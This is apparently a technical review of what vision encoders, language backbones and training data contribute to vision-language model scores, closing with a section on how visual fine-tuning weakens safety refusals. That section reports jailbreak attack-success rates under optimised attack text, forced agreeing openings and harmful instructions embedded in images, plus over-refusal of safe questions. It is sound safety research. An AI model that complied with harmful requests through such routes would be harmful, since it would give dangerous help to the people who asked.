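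Tiong and colleagues used factor analysis, a method for finding a few hidden quantities that explain why some scores rise and fall together. Captioning and question answering shared one dominant factor, probably a general ability with images and text. After removing its influence, they found six more. One covers captioning, two distinguish written answers from multiple choice, two distinguish reading text from reasoning, and the last covers spatial relations.

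Answer length also had a strong effect. Fine-tuning on tasks with answers of one to three words left scores on other short-answer tasks almost unchanged, but greatly reduced scores on tasks with answers of more than 40 words. In a leaderboard regression, an encoder that mostly appears in models trained to give short answers could therefore look better on short-answer benchmarks, even if its image features are no better.

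The factors describe tasks rather than components, and the four models differ in several parts at once, so the analysis can't show whether a better encoder or a better backbone would improve reading. The factors also depend partly on the choice of models. When each model was left out in turn, factors estimated from the other three fitted MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl fairly well (errors of 14.2 and 16.3) but LLaVA and BLIP-2 much worse (63.0 and 85.6). The error for LLaVA fell to 25.2 after Tiong and colleagues also excluded BLIP-2, whose training was more thorough. They conclude that the factors are robust, but BLIP-2's poor fit makes it doubtful that the factors apply to today's much stronger models.

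### Accurate predictions with uncertain coefficients

A regression can predict scores well even when its coefficients are very poor estimates of what the components do. In matrix factorisation, for example, we can add any list d to SigLIP's entry in Y and subtract d from U_m for every model with SigLIP, and all the predictions stay the same. The known scores therefore can't determine how much of a model's performance comes from SigLIP and how much from the rest of the model. The method chooses between these solutions by penalising large numbers, which tends to assign whatever the SigLIP models have in common to SigLIP or their family, whatever the cause.

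The method also derives a model's own list from its other scores, which already reflect the model's encoder. If a better encoder raises 20 known scores, the method can predict a high 21st score without using the encoder label. The encoder's estimated influence could then be close to zero even though the encoder caused the improvement. The same problem arises when a leaderboard regression includes a general benchmark score to control for a model's overall quality.

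Zhao, Dang and colleagues fitted another regression, the Separable Law, to published models. They used it to choose a backbone size and image size within a computing budget, from options left out of the fit. On average, the chosen option's error rate was 0.76 points above that of the best one available, compared with 4.09 to 7.56 points for three simple rules. But in nine of the 12 fits for InternVL models, the exponent for the number of image vectors stopped at the highest value allowed, so the data didn't determine it. The term for backbone size also doesn't measure the effect of the backbone alone. This does little harm when choosing among the existing models, but it would mislead a developer who planned to enlarge only the backbone.

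### When better data comes with the new encoder

Suppose a model with the old encoder and without the better training data scores 80. The new encoder adds 2 points, the better data adds 3, and the two effects don't interact. Of 100 models with the old encoder, 30 have the better data, compared with 80 of 100 with the new encoder.

| | Ordinary data | Better data | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old encoder | 80 (70 models) | 83 (30 models) | 80.9 |
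| New encoder | 82 (20 models) | 85 (80 models) | 84.4 |

The new encoder adds 2 points in both data columns, but the averages differ by 3.5. A regression that doesn't include the training data would give 3.5 as the encoder's effect. Writing E for the encoder and D for the data, each equal to 1 for the newer or better version and 0 otherwise,

score = 80 + 2E + 3D + error

average with new encoder − average with old encoder = 2 + 3 × (0.8 − 0.3) = 3.5

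The extra 1.5 points are omitted-variable bias. In general,

estimated effect = true effect + effect of omitted variable × difference in how common it is

Under the same pattern, an encoder that added nothing would appear to add 1.5 points, and one that lowered scores by 1.5 points would appear to have no effect.

Adding more models doesn't remove this bias. If scores also vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points, the 200 models give a 95 per cent interval of about 2.8 to 4.2 for the encoder's effect. With 2,000 models in the same proportions, the interval narrows to about 3.3 to 3.7, which still excludes the true value of 2.

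Including the release date in the regression removes only part of the bias unless the date perfectly predicts which models have better data. Suppose that 90 per cent of the models with better data are recent, compared with 20 per cent of the rest, regardless of encoder. Including the date then lowers the estimate from 3.5 to about 2.9. The remaining 0.9 points of bias come from differences in data among models of similar age.

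### When an encoder and a backbone always appear together

Measuring the missing variable can remove omitted-variable bias. In some tables, however, two components always appear together, so a regression can't separate their effects, even with perfect records. Statisticians call this aliasing. For example, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL models combine the company's encoder with its Qwen2.5 backbone. In this table, a 1 means that a model has the component, and the reference is CLIP with Llama 2.

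| Model | SigLIP | Qwen encoder | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prismatic: CLIP, Llama 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prismatic: SigLIP, Llama 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prismatic: CLIP, Llama 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prismatic: SigLIP, Llama 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

This is a design matrix, the table of inputs to a regression. The four Prismatic models include every pairing of two encoders and two backbones, so their SigLIP and Llama 3 columns differ, but the Qwen encoder and Qwen2.5 columns are identical.

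If the Qwen models score 12 points above the reference, the regression can determine only that

β_Qwen encoder + β_Qwen2.5 = 12

Coefficients of 12 and 0, 0 and 12, or 20 and −8 all give the same predictions. Some software drops one column and assigns all 12 points to the other. Ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, gives about 6 to each, but that equal split comes from the penalty, not the scores.

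Adding the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL would not help, because it has the same two entries. The 210-model grid includes a model with CLIP and Qwen2.5, which would make the columns differ. But that model was trained on only about 1.2 million samples, far fewer than Alibaba used for its own models. The regression would then estimate the backbone's effect from this model, and the coefficient for Alibaba's encoder would include the effect of Alibaba's additional data.

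The 108-model table has similar problems. Its columns for NFNet and the OpenFlamingo family are identical. Prismatic is the only family in which the encoder label varies, so a regression with a separate term for each family would get all its information about encoders from Prismatic. The other 45 models could help estimate the effect of backbone size, but not the difference between CLIP and SigLIP.

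### Counting related models as independent

Models from one family share code, data and training choices, so their scores tend to be too high or too low together. Suppose that every family has m models, that each family uses only one encoder, and that the errors of two models from the same family have a correlation of ρ. The number of independent models that would give the same precision is

effective number = number of models ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

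If 60 models come in six families of ten, and errors within a family have a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 60 ÷ 5.5, or about 11 independent models. Suppose three families use the old encoder and three the new one, and the errors have a standard deviation of 4 points. An ordinary regression then gives a standard error of 1.0 for the encoder's effect, but the correct value is 2.4. A gap of 3.5 points between the encoders would look like very strong evidence of an effect if the standard error were 1.0, but could easily be due to chance when it is 2.4.

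Grouping by developer accounts for only some of these relationships. InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA come from different developers, but all have versions with a Vicuna backbone. A mixed model can include a second grouping factor for the backbone if enough backbones appear with several encoders.

Related models can also make predictions look more reliable than they are. Prismatic includes four versions of one recipe, each trained for a different length of time. If a researcher randomly hides one version's score on a benchmark, the other three versions' scores usually remain visible. Hiding the scores of a whole family of models would be a harder test of whether components predict performance.

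Zhao, Xu and colleagues came closer to such a test when they added seven models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. With 20 per cent of the new models' scores known, the version with profiles had a typical error of 0.297 on the old datasets, barely better than the 0.303 from simple averages. With half the scores known, the error was 0.228 with profiles and 0.311 with simple averages. These figures combine accuracy with another kind of score, so they are not percentage points. Knowing some of a new model's scores therefore helps much more in predicting its performance than knowing its encoder, size and family.

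### Choosing which models to publish

Developers can add a model to the leaderboard by submitting code to OpenCompass, which helps with the evaluation. The scores therefore come from a common testing process, but developers still choose which models to submit, and they may train several versions and release only the best.

If the scores of equally good versions of a model vary with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of two scores on average 1.1 points above their true mean, and the best of ten scores 3.1 points above it. If developers try ten versions with a new encoder but only two with the old one, and report only the best of each, the new encoder scores about 2 points higher on average even if it is no better.

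Selection can also hide a real improvement. Suppose models with the old encoder average 80 and models with the new one average 82, both with a standard deviation of 3, but developers publish only models that score above 82. They publish about a quarter of the first group and half of the second. The published models average 83.8 and 84.4, so the 2-point improvement shrinks to 0.6. Models with the old encoder need some other advantage to pass 82, such as a better backbone or a lucky run, which offsets most of the encoder's disadvantage.

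A regression can't show which of these effects is larger because the table leaves out unpublished models. A list of every version a developer trained, including the failures, would help more than adding published models to the table.

### Training on the test

Test contamination means that a model's training data included questions or answers from a benchmark. If a model has memorised a share c of the questions and answers the others with accuracy a, its score is

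c + (1 − c) × a

A model with an accuracy of 80 per cent would score 82 if it memorised a tenth of the questions. If only models with the new encoder had this advantage, the encoder would appear to add 2 points. Contamination also makes real improvements look smaller, because raising the accuracy on the other questions from 80 to 82 per cent would raise the score by only 1.8 points.

Training on the same type of task can have a similar effect even if the test questions stay secret. Tiong and colleagues avoided InstructBLIP, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL because their developers had fine-tuned them on many question-answering datasets. A leaderboard regression that excluded such models would lose much of its data. It would be better to record which datasets each model trained on, but developers often don't publish this.

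### Comparing models within a family

The most useful comparisons in a public table are between models that differ in only one component. Prismatic contains 15 models that pair each of five backbones with CLIP, SigLIP, and SigLIP plus DINOv2. They form a full factorial design within a much larger table, so anyone with the scores can calculate main effects and variance shares. The models share a developer and a codebase, which removes many of the differences between families. However, the results apply mainly to that developer's recipe, and there is only one model for each pairing.

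Within-family comparisons also depend on correct family labels. In the expanded table of 115 models, Zhao, Xu and colleagues put two DeepSeek-VL2 models in the Qwen family and list their encoder as CLIP. In a regression with family terms, differences between DeepSeek and Qwen models would therefore count as differences between encoders within one family.

A mixed model combines comparisons within developers and between them. If the new encoder leads by 2 points within developers and by 5 points between them, and both estimates are equally precise, the mixed model gives an effect of 3.5. This average is valid only if the developers who use the new encoder aren't generally better or worse than the rest. If better-funded developers adopted it first, the 5-point difference includes their other advantages. Adding another predictor, the share of each developer's models that use the new encoder,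 separates the two comparisons. The encoder's coefficient is then the within-developer estimate of 2.

### How strong a hidden difference would have to be

When no record of the training data exists, a researcher can calculate how the estimate would change under different assumptions. For an estimated effect of 3.5 points, the bias formula gives:

| True encoder effect if better data adds | 20-point difference in how common it is | 50-point difference | 80-point difference |
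|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.3 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| 3 points | 2.9 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 5 points | 2.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

If training data is the only missing variable and better data adds at most 3 percentage points, the encoder must add at least 0.5. If better data could add 5 points, the encoder might lower the score. These calculations don't reveal the encoder's true effect, but they show which facts about the training data would change the conclusion.

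### Checking a regression against the grid

A researcher can test how well a regression recovers known effects by hiding most of the 210-model grid to imitate the gaps in a public table. If the table contained only CLIP with SmolLM2 and SigLIP2 with Qwen2.5, which average 40.5 and 54.5 over 11 benchmarks, SigLIP2 would appear to add 14 points. Across the three backbones in the full grid, it adds only 5.3 on average, so most of the apparent effect comes from the better backbone, Qwen2.5.

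Adding SigLIP2 with SmolLM2 to the table would let an additive regression separate the two components and estimate the encoder's effect at 5.1 points, close to the correct average. For POPE, however, the same three models give an estimate of 18.3 points. The encoder's actual effect on POPE averages 8.5 points in the full grid and is only 0.8 with Qwen2.5. The regression fits all three POPE scores exactly, but it predicts 71.7 for the missing model, CLIP with Qwen2.5, which actually scores 89.2.

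## Training data that comes with each component

Even in a controlled experiment, replacing one pretrained encoder with another also changes the training images, any captions paired with them, the training objective, the input resolution and the amount of computation. The measured "encoder effect" is therefore the combined effect of all these differences.

The bundles can differ enormously. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Data or Language Supervision*, give these figures for three well-known encoders, counting an image again each time the encoder sees it:

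| Encoder | Learns from | Images seen in training | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | images alone | 0.38 billion | 1,000 |
| CLIP | images with captions | 12.8 billion | 73,000 |
| SigLIP | images with captions | 40 billion | more than 100,000 |

A language backbone also brings the effects of the text it was trained on. *Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025) trained language models of five sizes on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and then built vision-language models from them. Visual scores generally rose with both model size and the amount of text, at rates that varied by task. Differences in text training alone can therefore give two backbones with the same architecture different visual ability.

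### One backbone, two kinds of text tuning

Developers often tune a language backbone to follow instructions before it is connected to an encoder. *Context-Informed Grounding Supervision* (2025) isolates the effect of this step. The researchers tuned three language models in two ways on 29,000 text examples. In ordinary tuning, the model learns to answer from the question alone. In the new method, a relevant passage precedes the answer and the training loss covers only the answer, which encourages the model to rely on the passage. Each tuned model then became the backbone of a vision-language model, with identical LLaVA training.

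| | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE F1, ordinary tuning | 84.7 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| POPE F1, tuning with passages | 85.5 | 87.7 | 88.8 |
| CHAIR, ordinary tuning | 9.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 |
| CHAIR, tuning with passages | 7.3 | 8.6 | 7.2 |

The CHAIR scores come from AMBER, another hallucination benchmark, and lower is better. By the variance-share formulas, the choice of language model accounts for 93 per cent of the variation in POPE scores and the tuning method for 6 per cent. For CHAIR, the language model accounts for 25 per cent, the tuning method for 61 per cent, and interaction plus noise for the rest. Llama 2 tuned with passages hallucinates less in its descriptions than Qwen2.5 with ordinary tuning. The share of objects it mentions rose slightly, as it did for the other two models, so it doesn't hallucinate less by saying less.

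A table that lists only "Llama 2" as the backbone would not show this difference. Each combination has only one score, but CHAIR scores improved with all three language models.

### Equal compute over a model's lifetime

Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, took the encoder's bundle apart. A conventional encoder has been through its own pretraining, has parameters that only image data uses, and sits before the language backbone. They compared four designs that keep different parts of this combination:

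| Design | Separate pretraining | Parameters only for images | Placed before the backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained encoder | yes | yes | yes |
| Encoder trained from scratch | no | yes | yes |
| Vision modules inside the backbone | no | yes | no |
| Encoder-free | no | no | no |

The encoder-free model maps image patches into the backbone through a single linear layer. The design with vision modules adds weights to the backbone's first eight layers. Image vectors pass through both the added and the shared weights, while text passes through only the shared ones.

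Every network started from random weights, including the language backbones, which had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters in the main comparisons. The designs shared a backbone architecture, the same sources of text and images, and a mixture of 70 per cent text and 30 per cent image-caption sequences. Each image became 256 vectors. Brown and colleagues then matched the designs on lifetime compute:

lifetime compute = encoder pretraining + text-only pretraining + joint training on text and images

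A design that uses 15 per cent of the budget for encoder pretraining leaves only 85 per cent for joint training. The budget excludes instruction tuning, which was the same for every model. The final score averages 16 benchmarks, none of which is a dedicated hallucination or safety test.

With the 1.7-billion-parameter backbone and 15 per cent of the budget spent on pretraining, the results were:

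| Encoder | What it learned in pretraining | ImageNet accuracy before joint training | Average of 16 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | nothing | | 49.0 |
| WebSSL | patterns in images alone | 61.5 | 49.3 |
| Cap | to write captions | 72.0 | 48.3 |
| MetaCLIP | to match images with captions | 73.0 | 47.5 |
| CapPa | to write captions, often all words at once | 69.6 | 47.2 |

Separate pretraining brought no clear benefit, and the encoder that was worst at recognising ImageNet photographs produced the best full model. With the 4-billion-parameter backbone, the encoder trained from scratch led more clearly, scoring 51.2 against 46.5 to 48.1 for three pretrained encoders. Pretraining took 27 per cent of the budget in that comparison. Doubling the budget had added 3.4 points for the encoder trained from scratch, so losing 27 per cent should lower the score by about 1.5 points. That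 leaves a gap of 1.6 to 3.2 points that the smaller budget does not explain.

Most developers download a pretrained encoder. To imitate this, Brown and colleagues gave every model the same joint training, regardless of how much pretraining its encoder had already received. The full model scored 43.2 with the least-pretrained MetaCLIP encoder, 41.6 with the most-pretrained one, and 43.5 with an encoder trained from scratch.

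Models with parameters reserved for images scored higher. At the longest training budget with the smaller backbone, the model with an encoder trained from scratch scored 48.9, the model with vision modules inside its backbone scored 49.2, and the encoder-free model scored 44.8. In a shorter test, adding the encoder's 0.4 billion parameters to the shared backbone didn't help the encoder-free model. The vision modules also worked better in early layers. A simpler version scored 45.0 with them in the first eight layers and 35.1 with them in the last eight.

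### Does this make pretrained encoders unnecessary?

These results separate the value of having an encoder from the value of pretraining it, but they don't imply that random weights could replace SigLIP2 in LLaVA-1.5. The pretrained encoders in the experiment learned from the same images that the full models later trained on. A released encoder contains information from billions of other images, an advantage the experiment excludes by design.

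All the models were also trained on captions generated by Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-32B. That keeps the comparison fair, but Qwen2.5-VL has its own encoder, and training on its detailed captions may give a new encoder some of what it would have learned in pretraining.

The backbone's earlier training matters as well. In another test, Brown and colleagues started from a language model that had already trained on a trillion tokens of text. An encoder trained from scratch reached 48.6, against 43.5 for a free MetaCLIP encoder. The MetaCLIP encoder trailed by 5.1 points, compared with 0.3 when the backbone also started from random weights. A higher learning rate for the encoder closed part of the gap. The effect of encoder pretraining therefore seems to depend on backbone pretraining, although the training schedules differed too. The models in this test also saw roughly 300 million image-caption pairs,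 going by the paper's description of its data. LLaVA-1.5's alignment stage has 558,000, too few for an encoder with random weights to learn much.

Better general scores may not mean fewer hallucinations. The study's closest measure of hallucination is SugarCrepe, which tests whether a model prefers a correct caption over one with a changed object, attribute or relation. All the designs, including the encoder-free model, scored between 78 and 80 per cent. They still scored about 65 per cent when given an unrelated image, so many of the answers can be guessed from the wording alone. Neither encoder pretraining nor parameters reserved for images made a noticeable difference on this test.

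### From encoder pretraining to preference tuning

Most models go through several training stages, each with its own data. *LoopVL* (2026) describes a model that went through language pretraining, alignment, further training on images and text, supervised tuning and reinforcement learning. Its supervised tuning used 16.8 billion tokens, and LLaVA-1.5's entire instruction set made up 3.3 per cent of them. If two such models differ in both a component and the data used at any stage, the effect of the data on their scores can be mistaken for an effect of the component.

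**Encoder pretraining.** Captions that name objects can teach an encoder to distinguish things that look alike. If the encoder confuses them, the backbone can't reliably tell them apart. Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of captions separately from the amount of data by training small versions of CLIP and DINO with the same architecture on the same 10 million images. The two were almost equal on ImageNet (65.8 and 66.4 per cent), but CLIP was far better at telling car models apart (74.7 against 54.1). As the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, CLIP scored 7.5 points higher than DINO on reading text in images and about the same on general questions, reasoning, and documents and charts. The tests didn't include a separate hallucination score.

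Liu, Zhang and colleagues also trained CLIP with SigLIP's objective, and the full model's average score fell slightly, from 41.4 to 40.8. The objective may therefore explain little of SigLIP's usual lead over CLIP. SigLIP's larger training set and higher resolution seem likelier causes.

Later training can reduce such differences. Brown and colleagues kept training the encoders during joint training, and WebSSL scored 39.8 on text and charts, close to MetaCLIP's 40.3, although WebSSL had been pretrained on images alone. The LLaVA-1.5 recipe normally keeps the encoder frozen, which makes it harder to make up for what the encoder missed in pretraining.

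Captions used in the alignment stage could teach the connector to associate image features with the wrong words, because web captions often mention things that are not visible and captions written by another model can contain that model's hallucinations. In LLaVA-MORE, changing only these captions moved POPE scores by less than 1 point, though bad captions might do more harm in long descriptions. If each encoder had come with its own captions, these small differences would have been attributed to the encoder.

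**Instruction tuning.** Questions about absent objects teach a model that "no" can be the right answer, and instruction data with too few of them can make a backbone look prone to hallucination. Other instruction data may have almost no effect. *The Abstraction Gap in Vision-Language Causal Reasoning* (2026) reports POPE results for several models before and after fine-tuning on questions about causes and effects. For most models, accuracy, precision, recall and F1 hardly changed. MiniGPT-4's recall and F1 rose, but its precision fell slightly on the popular and adversarial splits, which would fit a model that had started to answer yes more often.

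Memory of the training images is another problem. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (2025) introduces POPEv2, which uses 500 COCO images that many models have trained on. Each image also appears with a black patch over one object, and the model is asked whether that object is present in each version. A model that still answers yes when the object is hidden may be relying on memory or on the rest of the scene. Running this test before and after a backbone swap would help show whether a gain on familiar images came from better use of visual evidence.

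**Preference tuning.** In this stage, the model sees a preferred and a rejected answer to the same question. The common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises

loss = −log σ(β × (gain of preferred answer − gain of rejected answer))

where an answer's gain is the increase in its log-probability since the start of this stage, σ is a function that maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. If the rejected answers mention absent objects, the model learns to avoid them. If the people or models choosing the answers favour long, detailed ones, hallucination could increase.

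Song, Yun and colleagues (2025) found in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* that this training also changes the encoder. They trained full models on 3 million instruction samples and then on 20,000 more examples, using either supervised tuning on the preferred answers or DPO on both the preferred and rejected answers. They then removed the encoder, froze it, and combined it with a new connector and a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-1.5B.

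| Average of 16 benchmarks | Original encoder | After supervised tuning | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP So400m | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2 So400m | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
| SigLIP2 giant | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

Replacing SigLIP with SigLIP2 adds 1.5 points, but giving the original SigLIP this training adds 2.3. Anyone who compared the two encoders without knowing how they were trained would attribute the gain to the encoder, although it came from data that developers usually associate with the full model. Most of the improvement was present after supervised tuning, and DPO added another 1.0 to 1.3 points.

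Song and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has more information than supervised tuning, which never uses the rejected answers. They also trained and tested the encoders with the same language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so part of the gain may be a better fit to that model. The benchmarks don't include a hallucination test.

The backbone can affect the encoder during training. An encoder classified ImageNet photographs 4.4 points more accurately after DPO training with a 7-billion-parameter language model than after training with a 0.5-billion-parameter one. Some of what a larger backbone contributes may therefore end up in the encoder's weights.

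### Adding data as a third factor

One way to deal with this confound is to vary the data deliberately. Brown and colleagues did so in a side experiment with a 1-billion-parameter backbone. They trained models with and without an encoder on either the detailed captions or the images' original web captions, and measured each model at two training lengths:

| Average of 16 benchmarks | Detailed captions | Web captions |
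|---|---|---|
| Encoder, shorter training | 32.9 | 29.4 |
| Encoder-free, shorter training | 29.1 | 26.9 |
| Encoder, twice the training | 36.3 | 35.5 |
| Encoder-free, twice the training | 31.0 | 27.3 |

After the shorter training, the encoder's lead is larger with detailed captions (3.8 points) than with web captions (2.5 points). Doubling the training reverses this, with leads of 5.3 points for detailed captions and 8.2 for web captions. Some of this variation may be noise. The encoder's learning rate matters even more. Reducing it to a hundredth of its normal value cut the 5.3-point lead to 0.2.

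A similar experiment on hallucination could test every combination of two encoders, two backbones and two instruction sets. One set could be LLaVA-1.5's, and the other could replace some of its samples with the same number of balanced questions about present and absent objects. With three runs of each of the eight combinations, that makes 24 models. Models that differ only in their instruction set can share an alignment run, so the experiment needs only 12 of those. At the speed reported for LLaVA-1.5, 6 hours per alignment run and 20 per instruction-tuning run, the work would take 552 hours, or 23 days on one eight-GPU machine.

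These invented POPE accuracies show what such an experiment could reveal:

| | Original data, weaker encoder | Original data, better encoder | Balanced data, weaker encoder | Balanced data, better encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong backbone | 82 | 85 | 84 | 88 |
| Weak backbone | 60 | 62 | 78 | 84 |

With the original data, changing the backbone adds 22.5 points on average, nine times the 2.5 points added by changing the encoder. With balanced data, each change adds 5 points. Most of the backbone's apparent advantage came from how the weak backbone responded to one instruction set, perhaps by answering yes too often.

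The design can estimate three interactions between pairs of factors, and one among all three:

| Interaction | What it measures | Size in the example | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone × data | change in the backbone's effect with balanced data | −17.5 | 1.6 |
| Encoder × data | change in the encoder's effect with balanced data | +2.5 | 1.6 |
| Encoder × backbone | difference in the encoder's effect between backbones | +0.5 | 1.6 |
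| All three | change in the encoder-backbone interaction with balanced data | +3.0 | 3.3 |

The standard errors assume that repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. Twenty-four runs would easily be enough to detect the interaction between backbone and data, but not the other interactions. Detecting a three-way interaction of 3 points would take many more runs. The results would apply only to these two data sets.

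### Models that learn from images and text together

All these designs assume that the encoder and the backbone exist separately before someone combines them, which is no longer always true. Stevens, in *On Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models*, names Qwen3.5 as the first model whose developers included images while training the text backbone. According to Brown and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 trained its encoder from scratch together with the backbone, and Google's Gemma 4 has no separate encoder.

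In an encoder-free model there is nothing to swap. Brown and colleagues measured how much each layer changed the image vectors, and found that the encoder-free model kept changing them through layers 4 to 13, which also process text. Replacing those layers would change the language model too. With vision modules inside the backbone, an affected layer computes roughly

output for an image vector = shared part + vision-only part

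The vision-only part learns to complement one shared part. Someone could copy it into another backbone of the same size, but its corrections would still be meant for the original weights. A low score would then show a mismatch between the two parts, like that between an old connector and a new encoder.

A joint model with a separate encoder does allow a swap, but its backbone was never a text-only model. Starting from a text-only version would also change the order of the training data. In a fairly short experiment, Brown and colleagues varied when image-caption examples first appeared in training but kept their number the same. Models trained on images from the start averaged 42.5, while those that began a quarter of the way through averaged 35.0. With six times the training budget and a larger share of images, the delay mattered much less for models with an encoder, which scored 48.6 when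 images were introduced three quarters of the way through and 49.3 when they were included from the start. The encoder-free model still lost 5.6 points.

For joint models, it makes more sense to change one ingredient of the training and retrain the model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports that visual understanding improved steadily as text rose from 0 to 80 per cent of the training data, with the amount of visual data fixed. A developer might credit such a gain in a conventional model to a better language backbone, but a joint model processes both kinds of data with the same weights, so the gain comes from the text data and the additional training that came with it.

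That additional training matters because more text does not always help when total compute is fixed. When Brown and colleagues tested this, models averaged 43.0 with 50 per cent of sequences containing only text, 43.4 with 70 per cent and 41.2 with 90 per cent. They chose their mixture using only the model with an encoder trained from scratch, so the best mixture may differ for other designs.

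## Safety scores and the language backbone

The language backbone is often a chat model that was trained to refuse harmful requests before anyone connected it to a vision encoder, so one might expect a safer backbone to make a safer vision-language model. The simplest test is to send the same harmful requests, without images, to a language model and to the vision-language model built on it. Any difference must come from visual fine-tuning, because the encoder has nothing to process.

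### The same requests before and after visual fine-tuning

In *How Many Are in This Image?*, Tu, Cui and colleagues (2023) made this comparison for four pairs of models as part of their safety benchmark, Unicorn. They used 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then with attack text optimised against each model, and had GPT-3.5 judge the replies.

| Attack success (%) | Plain: before | Plain: after | Optimised: before | Optimised: after |
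|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-v0-7B | 2 | 20 | 95 | 98 |
| Vicuna-1.5-7B | 2 | 6 | 98 | 98 |
| Vicuna-1.5-13B | 1 | 1 | 94 | 97 |
| LLaMA-Chat-13B | 0 | 0 | 23 | 86 |
| Average | 1.3 | 6.8 | 77.5 | 94.8 |

Attack success with plain requests rose by an average of 5.5 points after visual fine-tuning. Most of that rise came from Vicuna-v0-7B, and two pairs showed no rise. But for LLaMA-Chat-13B, one of those two, attack success rose from 23 to 86 per cent under the optimised attack. Its safety training had weakened, but the plain requests were too easy to refuse for the change to show.

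### Harmful data or forgetting

Visual fine-tuning could weaken safety because its data contain harmful answers, or because the model forgets how to refuse after training on thousands of examples without refusals. Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024) tried to separate these causes in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*. They used Llama-Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to find 247 harmful samples in LLaVA-1.5's training data, then retrained LLaVA-1.5 without them.

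The models were tested on text from XSTest, which has 200 unsafe questions and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, such as how to kill a Python process. They were also tested on harmful requests with an instruction to begin the reply by agreeing.

| Answered (%) | Unsafe questions | Safe questions | Harmful requests with forced opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 9.5 | 74.0 | 69.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 26.5 | 91.2 | 78.3 |
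| LLaVA-1.5-7B, cleaned data | 22.5 | 83.1 | 73.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 5.5 | 75.2 | 49.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 10.0 | 85.2 | 74.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B, cleaned data | 6.5 | 83.2 | 63.5 |

On the unsafe questions, cleaning the data undid 4 of the 17 points by which the 7B model had worsened, and 3.5 of the 4.5 points for the 13B model. With the forced opening, it undid about half the rise in both. Harmful data therefore seem to explain part of the loss, but how much depends on the model and the test. The XSTest differences are also small, at eight questions for the 7B model and seven for the 13B, and they compare single training runs. Llama-Guard probably missed some harmful samples, so the loss that remains after cleaning is an upper limit on the effect of forgetting.

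On this test, the models became more willing to answer both safe and unsafe questions after visual fine-tuning, and were about as good as before at telling them apart, so "forgetting" may be the wrong word for some of the change. LLaVA-1.5-7B answers 17 points more of the unsafe questions than Vicuna and 17 points more of the safe ones. The gap between the safe and unsafe answer rates is 64.5 points before visual fine-tuning and 64.7 after it. For the 13B pair, the gap grows from 69.7 to 75.2 points. Measured in log-odds, it hardly changes for either size.

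Before training, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?*, removed text that Llama-Guard flagged and images that a detector marked as unsafe. They then trained LLaMA-2-Chat 7B with the two LLaVA-1.5 stages. Attack success on harmful text still rose from 10.4 to 54.4 per cent. (Another table in the paper gives 58.6 for what seems to be the same model.) Unless the filters missed a great deal, harmful data aren't necessary for a large loss of safety. The study doesn't include the same backbone trained on unfiltered data, so it can't show how much more safety would have been lost with the harmful data included.

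The model kept its other abilities, averaging 51.4 both before and after on seven text benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and languages. Its refusals of harmless XSTest questions fell from 68.0 to 19.6 per cent, which again looks like a general drop in refusals.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the training with some of the backbone's layers frozen. Freezing layers 6 to 14, which earlier research had linked to refusals, lowered attack success on text from 58.6 to 41.3 per cent. Freezing the layers below or above them didn't help. So part of the safety loss comes from changes to the weights in layers 6 to 14, but freezing them recovered only about a third of it. On harmful requests with images, attack success fell only from 97.3 to 91.5 per cent.

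### Text safety training and harmful images

That last result suggests that a backbone could keep its text safety training and still comply with harmful requests when an image is involved. Two experiments that added safety training after visual fine-tuning support this. Zong and colleagues built VLGuard, a set of 2,000 images and about 3,000 instructions and answers, and compared it with a text-only safety set on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Lee and colleagues applied preference tuning to a model built on Tulu-2, using preferences about either text alone or images.

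| Attack success (%) | LLaVA-1.5: text | LLaVA-1.5: images | Tulu-2 model: text | Tulu-2 model: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety data | 6.5 | 90.4 | 64.7 | 95.4 |
| Text-only safety data | 0.0 | 87.0 | 40.9 | 90.8 |
| Safety data with images | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.5 | 14.0 |

The LLaVA-1.5 image scores come from FigStep, a benchmark whose pictures contain written harmful instructions. In both experiments, text-only safety data made the models safer on text but barely changed their scores with images. Safety data with images improved both text and image scores.

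Lee and colleagues also tested VLGuard with two backbones, which allows a rough comparison between backbone and safety data:

| Attack success, text / images (%) | No safety data | VLGuard mixed in | VLGuard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 54.4 / 96.2 | 44.8 / 3.1 | 0.7 / 0.7 |
| Vicuna-1.5 | 58.7 / 97.3 | 51.1 / 8.0 | 1.0 / 1.1 |

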